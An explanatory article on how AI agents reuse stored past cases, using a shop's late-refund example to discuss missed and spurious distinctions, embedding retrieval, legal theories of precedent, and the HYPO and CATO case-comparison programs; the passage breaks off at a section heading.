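# Retrieval of precedent and failures to distinguish cases in agent decisions

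## What it means for an agent to decide from past cases

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes actions towards a goal, such as answering a customer, editing a file or issuing a refund. Many agents keep a record of the cases they have handled and look up similar ones when a new case arrives, so that the old outcome can guide the new one. The past case is the *precedent*, the new one is the *target case*, and the stored collection is the *case base*. The method goes wrong when the agent overlooks a difference between the two cases that ought to change the outcome.

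An agent might handle late returns for a shop whose written policy sets a deadline and leaves room for discretion after it. The case base holds one close precedent, in which a customer reported a fault at once but returned the goods late. The shop gave a refund and recorded the fault as the reason. Two new requests now arrive, both for faulty goods returned late. In request A, the customer has used the goods heavily. In request B, the customer did not report the fault at once.

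The agent refunds A. Its explanation cites the precedent (faulty goods, late return, refund) but doesn't mention the heavy use. Suppose the policy allows staff to refuse a late refund on heavily used goods. Heavy use is then a *material difference*, meaning one that justifies a different outcome under the standard that governs the decision. The agent's error is a *missed distinction*, which means following a precedent despite a material difference. A clerk who noticed the wear might still have given the refund and explained why, but there is no sign that the agent noticed it.

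Request B invites the opposite error. The agent could refuse B on the ground that the earlier customer reported the fault at once and this one did not. If prompt reporting has no bearing under the policy, the refusal rests on a *spurious distinction*, a departure from precedent over a difference that is not material. (Whether it has a bearing is a fair question. The reason on file mentions only the fault, and legal theories of when a precedent binds disagree about how much the other facts of the old case count.)

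Correcting one error tends to cause the other. An agent told to look for differences will always find some, because no two cases are identical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* notes that they differ at least in time or place. An agent that ignored its case base would never miss a distinction, but it would also gain nothing from past cases.

### Why anyone decides from cases

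The usual argument for deciding from past cases is consistency, meaning that two customers in the same position should get the same answer whenever they write in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this argument, but adds that equality gives no reason to repeat an earlier decision if it was a mistake. This limit matters a good deal for stored records. The argument for consistency is strongest where the rules permit more than one answer and the first decision picked one of them.

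Discretion clauses often produce cases that the written rules don't settle. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, ran refund decisions under a paraphrase of the policy of Steam, an online game store. The policy guarantees a refund within 14 days of purchase and under two hours of play, and it sends every other request to a review with no promised result. One customer asked for a refund 9 days after buying a game and after 3 hours of play, because an update since the purchase had removed the online co-op mode that the store page advertised. The playing time puts this request outside the guarantee, and the policy doesn't say how the review should decide it. In the design that Yao and colleagues study, past decisions appear beside the policy text because they can show how reviewers have used their discretion, but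 the written rules still govern.

People also consult old cases to save effort. Someone who trusts their own earlier decision can use it as a shortcut to the right answer, and will reconsider it if doubts arise. Agent builders want to save effort in the same way, and they often succeed. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, gave a small language model records of past attempts at household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. It completed 83.6% of new tasks, compared with 29.9% for the same model with no examples. That comparison combines figures from several papers, and the records came from a scripted expert, which favors the method more than an agent's own uneven records would. Even so, the gap is large enough that turning off the memory is a poor way to stop agents from missing distinctions between cases.

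### The cycle from storing a case to recording the next one

Case-based reasoning has been a branch of AI since the 1980s. *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli, 2025) takes its standard description from a 1994 article by Aamodt and Plaza. It has four steps: retrieve relevant cases, reuse what they contain, revise the proposed solution to suit the new problem, and retain the result. Dividing the loop into store, retrieve, compare, decide or act, and record is more useful for tracing a missed distinction, because it makes comparison a separate step, which the older scheme leaves implicit in reuse and revision.

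**Store.** A language model by itself carries nothing over from one task to the next. Its memory is an external store that the surrounding program writes to and reads from, and the case base is part of that store. The contents of a record vary. Hatalis and colleagues define a full case as a problem, a solution, an outcome and some metadata, such as when and where the case arose. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent of the same name that keeps the task, the plan and whether the plan succeeded. In the refund experiments, a precedent is a short fact sheet followed by its decision, which is the case's *label*. Later steps cannot use anything the record omits. The shop's precedent contains nothing about wear, so the agent cannot tell whether the earlier goods were nearly new or nobody checked them for wear.

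**Retrieve.** Most agents find similar cases by *embedding similarity*. A model converts each text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with related meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The program then compares directions with the cosine measure:

$$\text{sim}(q, p) = \frac{E(q) \cdot E(p)}{\lVert E(q) \rVert \, \lVert E(p) \rVert}$$

Here $E(q)$ is the vector for the target case and $E(p)$ is the vector for a past one. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths makes the score depend only on their directions. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products sum to 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

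The agent copies the few records with the highest scores into its prompt, the text on which the model bases its answer. The simpler version of Memento works this way. *REM* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, adds a stage in which a language model reorders the candidates, and only the top one goes into the prompt, at the start of the run. Either way, the score measures how alike two texts are as a whole. The request differs from the precedent mainly in the words "heavily used", and nothing in the cosine formula marks those words as the ones that matter. Age raises a similar problem. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *From Storage to Experience* that outdated knowledge can still look highly relevant by its meaning. For example, a refund granted under last year's policy would match request A just as well.

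**Compare.** This is the step that goes missing. Zhou and colleagues write the behaviour of a case-based agent as

$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{c \in M} \mu(c \mid s, M)\; p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$$

The probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ with case base $M$ is a sum over the stored cases $c$. Each term multiplies the probability of retrieving that case, $\mu$, by the probability that the language model chooses $a$ given the situation and the case. The formula has factors for retrieval and generation but none for checking whether the case fits the situation. If the model checks, it does so while writing its answer, and the program neither requires nor records the check.

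*When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) reviews memory systems for agents that act in physical or simulated environments, and concludes that these systems generally supply the selected experience without explicitly testing whether its assumptions still hold. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that uses the histories of real software repositories, shows the consequences. In the failures it attributes to memory, agents tended to follow the remembered solution instead of reassessing it against the current task. It attributes a failure to memory only when memory visibly shaped the failing decision, so this finding describes such failures but doesn't measure how often they occur. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes more generally that an agent can retrieve the right record and still misjudge where it applies.

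**Decide or act.** The model produces a decision or the next action. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, it returns APPROVE or DENY with a one-sentence reason. In one approval for the customer who lost the co-op mode, the model wrote that, "as in similar past cases", the complaint was a valid ground for a discretionary refund. The retrieved cases did share the complaint, but one also concerned a player banned for cheating, and another a game bought 200 days earlier and played for 120 hours. These differences favour the customer, so the reason does not prove that the model missed a distinction. But the model could have given the same reason whether or not it had weighed the differences. This makes it poor evidence that the model compared the cases.

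**Record.** The program files the new case with its outcome, which makes it a possible precedent. The simpler version of Memento stores every case, while Hatalis and colleagues propose storing a case only if its estimated usefulness passes a threshold. If the shop's agent files its refund of A, the case base will include a refund on heavily used goods, and the next worn kettle will match that case more closely than A matched its own precedent. Agents tend to produce outputs that resemble the stored output of a similar past task, which researchers call *experience following*, so the agent may repeat the mistake.

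### A decision, a course of action or a lesson

An agent may look up three different kinds of things, and a difference between cases can cause errors at different points depending on the kind. In the return desk example, the agent retrieves a *decision* to refund or not. Whether that decision suits the new case depends on whether the facts that supported it still do, and whether any new fact counts against it.

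ALFWorld agents retrieve a course of action. Ferraz and colleagues store whole past runs as sequences of observations and moves, and insert the most similar ones into the prompt before the agent chooses its next move. Retrieval can happen once at the start or again during the task. The shop's agent might similarly retrieve the steps it took to pay the earlier refund: find the order, open a return, and send the money back to the customer's card. If the new customer paid with a gift voucher, the third step would be wrong even if the decision to refund was right.

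The remaining possibility is a *general lesson* that a person or program has drawn from several cases, such as "refund late returns when the goods are faulty". *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classes such lessons as strategy-based memory, and past solutions and past runs as case-based memory. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a commercial memory service that condenses past episodes into "reflections" about what tends to work. Its documentation, *Episodic memory strategy*, names customer support as an ideal use. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) argues for going further in this direction, on the view that learning from cases is a better use of them than presenting past answers.

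Lessons are short and can apply to situations that resemble no single past case, but they leave out the facts of the cases they came from. An agent that retrieves the precedent can at least compare request A with it and ask what is different. An agent with only the lesson can't make that comparison, and A fits the lesson perfectly because it is late and faulty. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of harmful memories, lists almost exactly this error among its customer-service risks. An agent remembers a seven-day no-questions return rule and stretches it to used or damaged goods. In the paper's illustration, a customer has scuffed a pair of shoes by wearing them outdoors, and the assistant replies that retailers typically accept light scuffing, since the customer is within the seven days.

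### How far the comparison with courts goes

Courts have worked on this problem for centuries, and their central method, *distinguishing*, also applies to agents. To distinguish a precedent is to decline to follow it because the current case is materially different, without calling the precedent wrong. The agent should have considered doing this with request A. Much else in legal practice has no counterpart in an agent's memory.

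An agent's past cases differ from court precedents most in their authority. A precedent in a common-law court has what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls practical authority. It partly makes the law what it is, and a later court that it binds must follow or distinguish it, even if the judges think it mistaken. A decision with merely theoretical authority is evidence of the right answer. Good reasons to believe it was correct are also reasons to decide the same way on the same facts, and it carries less weight if it looks doubtful. Agents' records usually have theoretical authority at most, and often nobody has settled whether they have even that. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) studies conflicts between an agent's memory and its written procedures where neither source counts as correct, so it can measure only which source an agent favors. Unlike most courts,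 a return desk's agent can therefore disregard the old refund as an error, and it should be able to, because some records will be errors.

Agent records also tend to lack reasons. A common-law judgment sets out the facts, the legal issue, the reasoning, the ruling and the result. The fact sheets of Yao and colleagues have only the facts and the result. AWS's records do include a field for justification, though the memory service generates it from the conversation. Without reasons it is hard to know how widely a case applies. In the Encyclopedia's example, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The decision against the manufacturer might cover beverages, consumables, or any article for human use, and readers rely on the court's reasoning to choose between them. The shop's precedent includes more than agent memory usually does, because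 someone wrote down that the fault was the reason for the refund. Without that note, request B would be much harder to decide, since the agent could not rule out that the shop gave the refund because the customer had reported the fault so quickly.

Courts are also more selective than an agent that appends every case. Most lawsuits are decided on who did what and create no precedent, which requires a ruling on a disputed point of law. When one party in court cites a precedent, the other also has a strong motive to find the fact that sets it apart from the present case. The customer in request A has no reason to draw attention to the wear, and nobody else in the exchange will bring it up unless the shop adds a step that looks for differences.

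## Legal tests for when a difference justifies a different outcome

A step that looks for differences between request A and the precedent will find the heavy use, along with many differences that don't matter. Stevens (2018), in *Reasoning by Precedent*, imagines a cruel parent who rewards one child for cleaning her room, punishes the other for the same thing, and claims to be consistent because one of them is missing a tooth. If every difference counts, any two decisions are consistent and a precedent never constrains anybody. Lord Leggatt, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, asked in a speech "what exactly does following a past decision involve", given that the facts of every case differ. Legal theorists have several answers, which lead to different decisions at the return desk.

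### Same case or similar case

A court follows a precedent when it decides a new case like an old one because the two are the same in every respect that matters to the law. It argues by analogy when the cases are merely similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only precedent can bind a court. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond (2006), in *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, adds that a case has no weight as an analogy if the court finds its rationale unconvincing.

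By this measure, most agent records are closer to analogies because they are only advisory. Legal theorists built the tests below for binding precedents, but whether or not the old decision is binding, we still need to know what it settles about the new case, assuming it was right. The tests address that question.

The binding part of a precedent is its *ratio decidendi* (Latin for the reason for deciding), the ruling of law on which the result rests. Any other remarks the judges make are *obiter dicta* and bind nobody. In the Encyclopedia's example, a trustee holding property for someone else's benefit wrongly transfers it to a recipient who pays nothing and doesn't know about the wrong. The court orders her to give it back. The ratio includes three facts: she received trust property, the transfer breached the trust, and she didn't pay. Her good faith and the trustee's legal power to make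 the transfer are also facts of the case, but neither forms part of the ratio.

Finding the ratio takes interpretation, because judges seldom state it and their exact wording wouldn't bind if they did. Arthur Goodhart proposed in 1930 to look instead for the facts that were necessary for the result. According to the Encyclopedia, the problem is that one fact has many true descriptions. The recipient paid nothing, so she also paid less than a reasonable price and less than the best price on the open market. The choice of description can decide the next case, because a recipient who pays a token sum may keep the property under the first description but must return it under the other two.

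The shop's clerk made this easier by recording the fault as the reason for the refund. On the natural reading, the ratio is that the shop refunds faulty goods even when they are returned late, and the prompt report is incidental.

### Rules that later courts may narrow

One long-standing account holds that a precedent lays down a rule that later courts apply, much as they would a statute. Distinguishing is hard to explain on this account. Suppose a precedent requires a person who received trust property without paying for it to give it back. A later recipient also paid nothing, but has already pledged the property as security for a loan. She meets every condition of the rule, yet a court may distinguish her case and let her keep the property.

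Joseph Raz, drawing on earlier work by A. W. B. Simpson, explained this as a limited power to rewrite the rule. The court must keep all the conditions of the old rule and add at least one more, which narrows the rule. The narrower rule must still justify the outcome of the precedent. In the loan case, the court could rule that a recipient who paid nothing must return the property unless she has relied on the gift to her disadvantage. This rule covers fewer people, and the first recipient, who had not relied on the gift, still has to return the property.

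Raz's account fits the results that courts reach, but it makes the power to distinguish seem odd. England's Court of Appeal cannot overrule the country's highest court but can distinguish its decisions, so on this account a lower court may amend a higher court's rules. Common lawyers also think that the law contained the unstated exception all along, not that the later court amended it. Raz suggested that a court should make only the changes that the earlier court would have made if it had faced the new facts, and Frederick Schauer proposed a presumption against distinguishing. According to the Encyclopedia, judges in practice observe neither limit.

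### Whether the power to narrow constrains anyone

The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin think Raz's conditions do not constrain judges at all, because a judge can replace any rule that fails the conditions with an equivalent one that passes (Rigoni, 2014, *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy*).

Suppose the shop regrets its earlier refund and wants to stop refunding late returns. It cannot narrow the rule to "refund faulty goods that come back on time", because that rule would not justify the earlier refund, which was for a late return. But it could adopt "refund faulty goods that come back on time or belong to order 1043", where 1043 is the earlier customer's order. This rule is narrower than the old one and still justifies the earlier refund, but it has the same effect on every later customer as the forbidden rule.

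Alexander and Sherwin set out their alternative in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2004) and, in Spanish, in *Los jueces como creadores de reglas* (2010). They want courts to treat the rule announced in a past case as a "serious rule". A court finds the rule, works out what it prescribes and follows it, even if the court's own best judgment favors a different outcome. They contrast this with a "natural model", in which a court gives past decisions only the weight they would have anyway, for instance because people have made plans around them. The natural model would be ideal for judges who never erred, but real judges do err, and Alexander and Sherwin expect them to favor the parties they see in the courtroom over the absent strangers who relied on the old decision.

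Alexander and Sherwin acknowledge that the main drawback of such rules is that they seem to resist change. Stevens points out that the rules would also do away with distinguishing, a loss Alexander and Sherwin accept so that precedent really constrains. Under a serious rule about faulty goods, the customer in request A gets the refund despite the heavy use, unless the shop overrules its precedent. That seems like a poor approach for a return desk, because few strangers make plans based on an old refund, and the shop's policy deliberately leaves room for discretion after the deadline.

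### A precedent as a settled balance of reasons

Lamond (2005), in *Do Precedents Create Rules?*, argues that a precedent is a decision about the balance of reasons in one case, not a rule, and that later courts must treat that decision as correct. The ratio states which facts the court found sufficient for the result despite the opposing considerations. In the trust case, the breach and the lack of payment outweighed the recipient's good faith. A later court may ask whether a new fact changes the result. It may not rely on good faith again, because the first court found it outweighed, and relying on it now would imply that the first court was wrong.

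Unlike Raz's conditions, this test requires the difference to be a reason for something. As the Encyclopedia describes it, the court considers whether the difference, added to the old facts, makes a better argument against the earlier result than the old facts made alone. Suppose the first trust case concerned jewellery and the next one concerns a house. The court must follow the precedent unless land raises a special consideration in this context. The trick with order 1043 fails this test because an order number is not a reason to give or refuse a refund.

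The test is hardest to apply for a judge who believes the precedent was wrong. The judge must accept a weighing that seems mistaken, then estimate how much a new fact adds to it. Alexander doubts that people can generally make such comparisons. McBride (2018), in *No Reasons*, argues that Lamond misdescribes Raz's account in important ways, so some of Lamond's criticism may not apply to Raz.

Stephen Perry and Michael Moore locate the binding force of a precedent in its underlying justification, so a court can distinguish a case to which that justification doesn't apply. Request A shows why this is too narrow. Presumably the shop refunds faulty goods because the customer did not get what she paid for, and this is as true of worn goods as of new ones. Heavy use adds a competing reason, that the customer has had a good deal of use out of the goods, but doesn't cancel the original one. The Encyclopedia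 likewise says that courts distinguish cases because of new considerations as well as because the old justification doesn't apply.

### Comparing the two cases directly

Defenders of analogy have to explain what makes a similarity relevant, and some have said little about this. Stevens quotes Edward Levi's book on legal reasoning, which leaves it to "each judge" to decide what counts as similar or different. Alexander, Sherwin and Schauer suspect that a judge in this position feels drawn to a result and then finds similarities to support it.

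Rigoni answers that the complaint applies at least as well to rules, because extracting a rule from a long opinion and deciding what its words cover also depend on judgment that nobody can fully spell out. Analogical theories can at least explain distinguishing, which strict rule theories ignore. Rigoni thinks the strongest are those of Lamond and the philosopher John Horty, in which the judge asks whether a new fact is a reason for one side. A judge who dislikes a precedent could still pretend that some trivial fact is a reason, but a dishonest judge could also pretend that the words of a rule mean something else, and neither kind of theory is meant to describe dishonest judges.

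(The labels are slippery. Rigoni follows Alexander and Sherwin in counting Lamond and Horty as analogical theorists. Stevens files them under rules, because they first extract a defeasible rule from the precedent, meaning one that other reasons can override, and then carry it over to the new case.)

Stevens believes that both approaches can survive the objections to them. Any realistic account leaves judges some discretion. Stevens prefers analogy because a judge who compares the two cases side by side is more likely to see both the best argument for following the precedent and reasons for distinguishing it. The comparison doesn't itself determine which differences are material, but it does address the failure in request A. An agent that works only from "faulty goods earn a refund" has no reason to look at the wear, while one that compares the two sets of facts line by line will at least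 come across it.

### The result model and the reason model

Horty (2011), in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, looks for the logic by which decisions in particular cases constrain later courts and still leave them some freedom. Formal models of this kind describe a case by its *factors*, which are typical fact patterns that each favour one side. The idea comes from HYPO and CATO, two programs for arguing from cases. The return desk needs four factors. A fault and a prompt report favour the customer, and lateness and heavy use favour the shop:

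- Precedent: {fault, prompt report, late}, with a refund
- Request A: {fault, prompt report, late, heavy use}
- Request B: {fault, late}

This assumes the customer in A reported the fault at once. It also assumes the earlier goods were not heavily used, which the shop's record doesn't establish. If they were, heavy use is not a difference between the cases.

In the *result model*, a precedent binds only cases that are at least as strong for the side that won. Let $P$ be the set of factors in the precedent and $X$ the set in the new case. A superscript $w$ picks out the factors that favour the precedent's winner, and $l$ those that favour its loser. The precedent binds when

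$$P^{w} \subseteq X^{w} \quad \text{and} \quad X^{l} \subseteq P^{l}$$

The symbol $\subseteq$ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. So the new case must have every factor that helped the winner, and it must not have any factor for the loser that the precedent lacked. Lawyers call this *a fortiori* reasoning. If the customer won on those facts, she must also win on facts that favor her more. The test does not consider the reason the first court gave for its decision.

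Horty's *reason model* builds on Lamond's account and does use the stated reason. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, gives compact definitions. A *reason* is a set of factors that all favour the same side. A decided case consists of its facts, its outcome and a rule $U \rightarrow w$, where $U$ is a reason that was present and favoured the winner. The decision ranks reasons against each other. For any reason $V$ on the losing side and any reason $W$ on the winning side,

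$$V < W \quad \text{whenever} \quad V \subseteq P^{l} \ \text{ and } \ U \subseteq W$$

The winning reason, and any larger reason that contains it, outranks every reason that the loser had in that case. The shop's precedent has the rule {fault} → refund, so it ranks {late} below both {fault} and {fault, prompt report}.

A later court may decide on a given ground as long as adding its decision to the earlier ones doesn't make two reasons each outrank the other. If every ground that passes this check favours the same side, the court must decide for that side. When the past cases are consistent with one another, a past decision for the other side blocks the new one if the ground of the new decision was present in the old case and the ground of the old decision is present in the new case.

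### Requests A and B under each test

| Test | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious rule | Refund | Refund |
| Raz's conditions | May refuse for heavy use, not for lateness alone | Seem to allow a refusal |
| Balance of reasons | May refuse for heavy use, not for lateness alone | Refund, unless slow reporting is itself a reason against one |
| Result model | Either outcome | Either outcome |
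| Reason model | May refuse for heavy use, not for lateness alone | Refund |

Every test except the serious rule lets the shop refuse **request A**. Under Raz's conditions, the shop can narrow the rule to "refund faulty goods unless the customer has used them heavily", because the narrower rule only adds a condition and still justifies the earlier refund. For Lamond, heavy use is a new fact that strengthens the argument against a refund. In the result model, the precedent doesn't bind because heavy use supports the shop, the losing side in the precedent, and was absent from that case.

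In the reason model, a refusal on the ground of heavy use ranks {heavy use} above {fault, prompt report}. This doesn't contradict the precedent, because heavy use was not one of its factors. A refusal on the ground of lateness would rank {late} above {fault}, which reverses the precedent's ranking. Lateness alone also fails under Raz's conditions, since a rule limited to punctual returns would not justify the first customer's refund. For Lamond, it fails because lateness was already weighed in the precedent and outweighed. The shop may refuse on the ground that the goods are both late and heavily used, since that combination was not weighed in the precedent.

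The result model allows a refusal of A that cites lateness alone, because the model applies only to the outcome and not to the ground given for it. This is a weakness wherever people will read the recorded ground as guidance for the next case.

None of these tests forbids a refund in A. They leave the shop to weigh heavy use against the fault, which the agent in the example did not do. In the reason model, this omission also affects later cases. If the agent refunds A and records "fault" as the reason, the new record ranks {fault} above {heavy use}, even though nobody compared the two. A later customer with the same factors as A would then be entitled to a refund.

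The tests give different results for **request B**. Under the result model, the precedent binds the shop only if the new case has every factor that helped the first customer. B lacks the prompt report, so it is a weaker case than the precedent and the shop may decide either way. Under the reason model, the shop needs a ground for refusing, and the only factor in its favour is lateness. The fault outweighed lateness in the precedent and is present again in B, so the shop must give the refund.

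Raz's conditions seem to agree with the result model. The shop could narrow its rule to "refund faulty goods if the customer reported the fault at once", which adds a condition that the first customer meets. But the narrower rule only removes B's claim to a refund under the precedent. It doesn't give the shop a reason to refuse, and the only reason available is lateness. A stricter version of the account would allow a court to add only exceptions that state the ground of its new decision. The shop would then have to write "refund faulty goods unless they are late", which doesn't justify the earlier refund. This stricter version always agrees with the reason model. Whether Raz's conditions allow the shop to refuse B therefore depends on whether a court may narrow a rule by adding any fact of the old case, or only by adding a reason for the new result.

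### Why a missing favourable fact divides the tests

Request A includes a reason for the shop that was absent from the precedent, while request B lacks a fact that helped the customer there. Under every test except the serious rule, a new reason for the side that lost the precedent may justify a different outcome. These tests differ on whether the loss of a favourable fact can do the same, because they are based on different explanations of the earlier win. Under the result model, the customer won because of everything in their favour, taken together, so the loss of any part reopens the question. Under the reason model, only the reason the clerk wrote down counts. If the fault was enough to outweigh lateness, the prompt report wasn't needed, and its absence changes nothing.

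In the reason model, either of two small changes to the example would let the shop refuse the refund in B. If the clerk had written "faulty and reported at once", the precedent would rank {late} below {fault, prompt report} but leave open how lateness compares with the fault alone. If a slow report counted against the customer in its own right, perhaps because the delay makes it harder to tell who caused the damage, B would contain a new factor in the shop's favour, which the shop could rely on just as it can rely on heavy use in A. Similarly, under Lamond's test, the lack of a prompt report matters only if the delay raises a consideration against the refund, beyond removing one in its favour.

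The reason model gives a definite answer to B, but the answer depends heavily on the clerk's note and on somebody's list of factors. A short note is doubtful evidence of the clerk's reasoning, because the clerk may have concluded that prompt reporting was irrelevant or may have just written down the most obvious fact. Judges' longer opinions raise the same difficulty, which formal models avoid by starting from cases in which somebody has already sorted the facts. If a record gives no reason, the cautious course is to credit the win to every favourable factor. The reason model then allows exactly the same outcomes as the result model.

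That caution also means that precedents rarely bind under the result model, because few customers will match an old case on every favourable point. A shop that wants to refuse can usually find something missing. If the policy gives no role to prompt reporting, refusing B on that ground is a spurious distinction, but the result model allows it. The result model is safer unless someone wrote the reasons with care, in which case the reason model is the better guide.

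### When the past decisions already conflict

The original reason model assumes that past cases are consistent, but those from a return desk with several clerks may not be. Suppose one clerk once refused a refund on goods that were faulty and late, where the customer had been slow to report the fault, and gave lateness as the reason. The case base now ranks {late} below {fault} and {fault} below {late}. Under the original definition, the shop could not decide any new case, because no decision would make the case base consistent again.

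Canavotto develops Horty's suggestion to require only that a new decision add no contradictions. She proves that the shop then always has at least one permissible decision, and that the past cases can never require both outcomes at once. The shop may now grant or refuse Request B, because a past decision supports each outcome and repeating either adds no contradiction. The answer to Request A doesn't change, because refusing it for lateness alone would rank {late} above {fault, prompt report}. The first clerk ranked them the other way, and the second clerk's decision didn't involve a prompt report, so this contradiction would be new.

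A program can carry out this check with a reasonable amount of computation by using Canavotto's shortcut, which needs at most one comparison for each past case on the opposing side and two for each past case on the same side. Comparing every possible pair of opposing reasons would be impractical for a long list of factors, because ten factors on each side give $2^{20}$ pairs, about a million, and each further factor doubles the number. Even with the shortcut, a person or program must first identify the factors in every case.

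## How HYPO and CATO find differences and argue about them

The factor lists used in the reason model and the result model go back to HYPO and CATO, programs that AI researchers wrote for American trade secret law in the 1980s and 1990s. Each program compares a target case with a precedent, picks out the differences that help one side, and prints the argument a lawyer could make from them. A person can follow the same steps on paper, so the programs also serve as a specification for the comparison step that agents tend to lack.

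A business that owns a trade secret, such as a recipe or a manufacturing process, can sue someone who takes it. Broadly, the business, as plaintiff, must show that the information was valuable, that it made reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, and that the defendant either got it by improper means, such as bribing an employee, or used it in breach of a confidence. Defendants tend to reply that anybody could have got the information legitimately, or that they developed it themselves. No formula determines how much secrecy is enough. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) presents HYPO as a program for domains like trade secret law, which don't necessarily have strong causal theories or well-understood regularities.

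### Dimensions

Raw facts are a poor basis for comparing cases. In one line of cases, courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car. The objects look nothing alike, but each was dangerous in a way nobody could see.

HYPO therefore compares cases along *dimensions*. A dimension is a legally relevant aspect of a case whose positions range from most favourable for the plaintiff to most favourable for the defendant. One dimension is the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff disclosed the secret, and the plaintiff's case gets weaker as the number rises. Another has eight steps for the plaintiff's security measures, from minimal precautions to nondisclosure agreements with employees. Some dimensions have only two positions, and a few have just one, such as a former employee bringing the plaintiff's tools to the defendant, which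 helps the plaintiff if it happened and otherwise doesn't come up. HYPO has 13 dimensions and a database of 33 cases.

At the return desk, lateness and wear would both be dimensions. A return two days late and a return sixty days late would be far apart on the lateness dimension, although both have the factor "late". A dimension gives only a direction, such as more wear being worse for the customer, and doesn't specify how much wear is too much. Past decisions narrow that down by showing the amounts of wear at which customers have won and lost.

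### Ranking the precedents

HYPO works out which dimensions apply to the target case and collects every stored case that shares at least one of them. It then ranks these cases by how *on point* they are. Let $T$ be the set of dimensions that apply to the target, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ the sets for two past cases. Then $C_1$ is more on point than $C_2$ when

$$T \cap C_2 \subsetneq T \cap C_1$$

The symbol $\cap$ means the elements two sets share, and $\subsetneq$ means the left-hand set is contained in the right-hand one and smaller. So the better precedent must share with the target everything the other one does, and something more. HYPO draws the result as a diagram called a claim lattice, with the target at the top and the most on-point cases just below it.

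HYPO ranks past cases by which dimensions they share with the target case, not by how many. In *USM Corp. v. Marson Fastener Corp.*, one of Ashley's main examples, the past case *Space Aero* shares three dimensions with the target and *Automated Systems* shares two. HYPO doesn't rank *Space Aero* higher, because its three shared dimensions don't include both of those that *Automated Systems* shares. Ranking by count would assume that every dimension carries the same weight, which nobody has shown.

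Suppose the return desk's case base also held a refusal on a heavily used kettle that came back late with no fault. Request A shares the fault, the prompt report and the lateness with the original precedent, and the lateness and heavy use with the kettle case. Neither set contains the other, so both cases stay at the top of the ranking. An agent that kept only the case with the most shared features would drop the kettle case, which is the only past case that involves heavy use.

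### The three-step argument

HYPO sets out its arguments in three steps, which Ashley (1988) calls "3-ply" in *Modelling Legal Argument*. One side cites a favourable precedent, the other side responds, and the first side rebuts the response. In the *USM* dispute, the steps go roughly as follows.

1. **Cite.** The plaintiff cites *Space Aero*, the only one of the most on-point cases that a plaintiff won.
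2. **Respond.** The defendant distinguishes it. The plaintiff in *USM* disclosed secrets to outsiders and the one in *Space Aero* did not. The defendant can also cite counterexamples, meaning cases at least as on point that went the other way. *Automated Systems* and *Crown Industries* both qualify.
3. **Rebut.** The plaintiff distinguishes the counterexamples in the same way. The plaintiff can also look for a past case in which the owner of the secret told as many outsiders, or more, and still won. Such a case shows that the disclosures are not fatal by themselves.

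Two cases can also differ in where they fall on a dimension they share. If the stolen information saved the defendant in *Space Aero* far more development time than it saved the defendant in *USM*, *Space Aero* was the stronger case for its plaintiff.

The response depends on what counts as a distinction. *Distinguishing* (Ashley, 1987) defines distinctions as factual differences that tie into justifications for treating the cases differently. HYPO's distinctions always meet this condition because every dimension on its list favours one side or the other. This keeps irrelevant facts, such as an order number or a missing tooth, out of the argument. It also excludes any relevant fact that fits none of the 13 dimensions, and the program doesn't indicate that it has left something out.

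For request A, the customer's side would cite the earlier refund. The shop's side would respond that these goods are heavily used and that the earlier goods were not, assuming the record shows this. To rebut that response, the customer's side would need a past case in which the shop refunded heavily used goods, but the only case on file is the original precedent. The shop may still decide to refund, but the wear is now on the record. Since a return desk has no opposing lawyer, the agent's program would have to generate the shop's response itself, even when the precedent seems to fit.

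### Testing a precedent with hypotheticals

HYPO takes its name from the hypothetical cases that law professors and judges put to students and advocates. Rissland, Ashley and Branting describe these as made-up cases that are often telling modifications of real ones. HYPO produces them by moving the target along one dimension or by adding or removing a dimension, and then runs the comparison again. According to Ashley's dissertation, the purpose is to test how sensitive a position is to change, especially if damaging new facts came to light or the other side discredited favourable ones. One worked example supposes that the plaintiff's disclosures in a real dispute, *Crown v. Kawneer*, were subject to restrictions.

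The return desk could do the same with close variants of request A, which are copies with one or a few facts changed. If the customer had used the goods for a week instead of a year, would the shop's side still have a distinction worth raising? If she had used them heavily because the shop's support line asked her to keep testing them, would that answer the distinction? These variants show which facts the decision depends on, so the agent can check those facts with the customer before deciding.

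Ashley judged that HYPO's performance compared favourably with that of judges and attorneys. His dissertation compares the program's points and responses with the court opinions in four disputes, and its citations with the notes in a legal treatise. Ashley chose and assessed the four cases himself. They show that the method can produce arguments lawyers would recognise, but they give little evidence of how often it would miss one.

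### CATO's factors and two kinds of distinction

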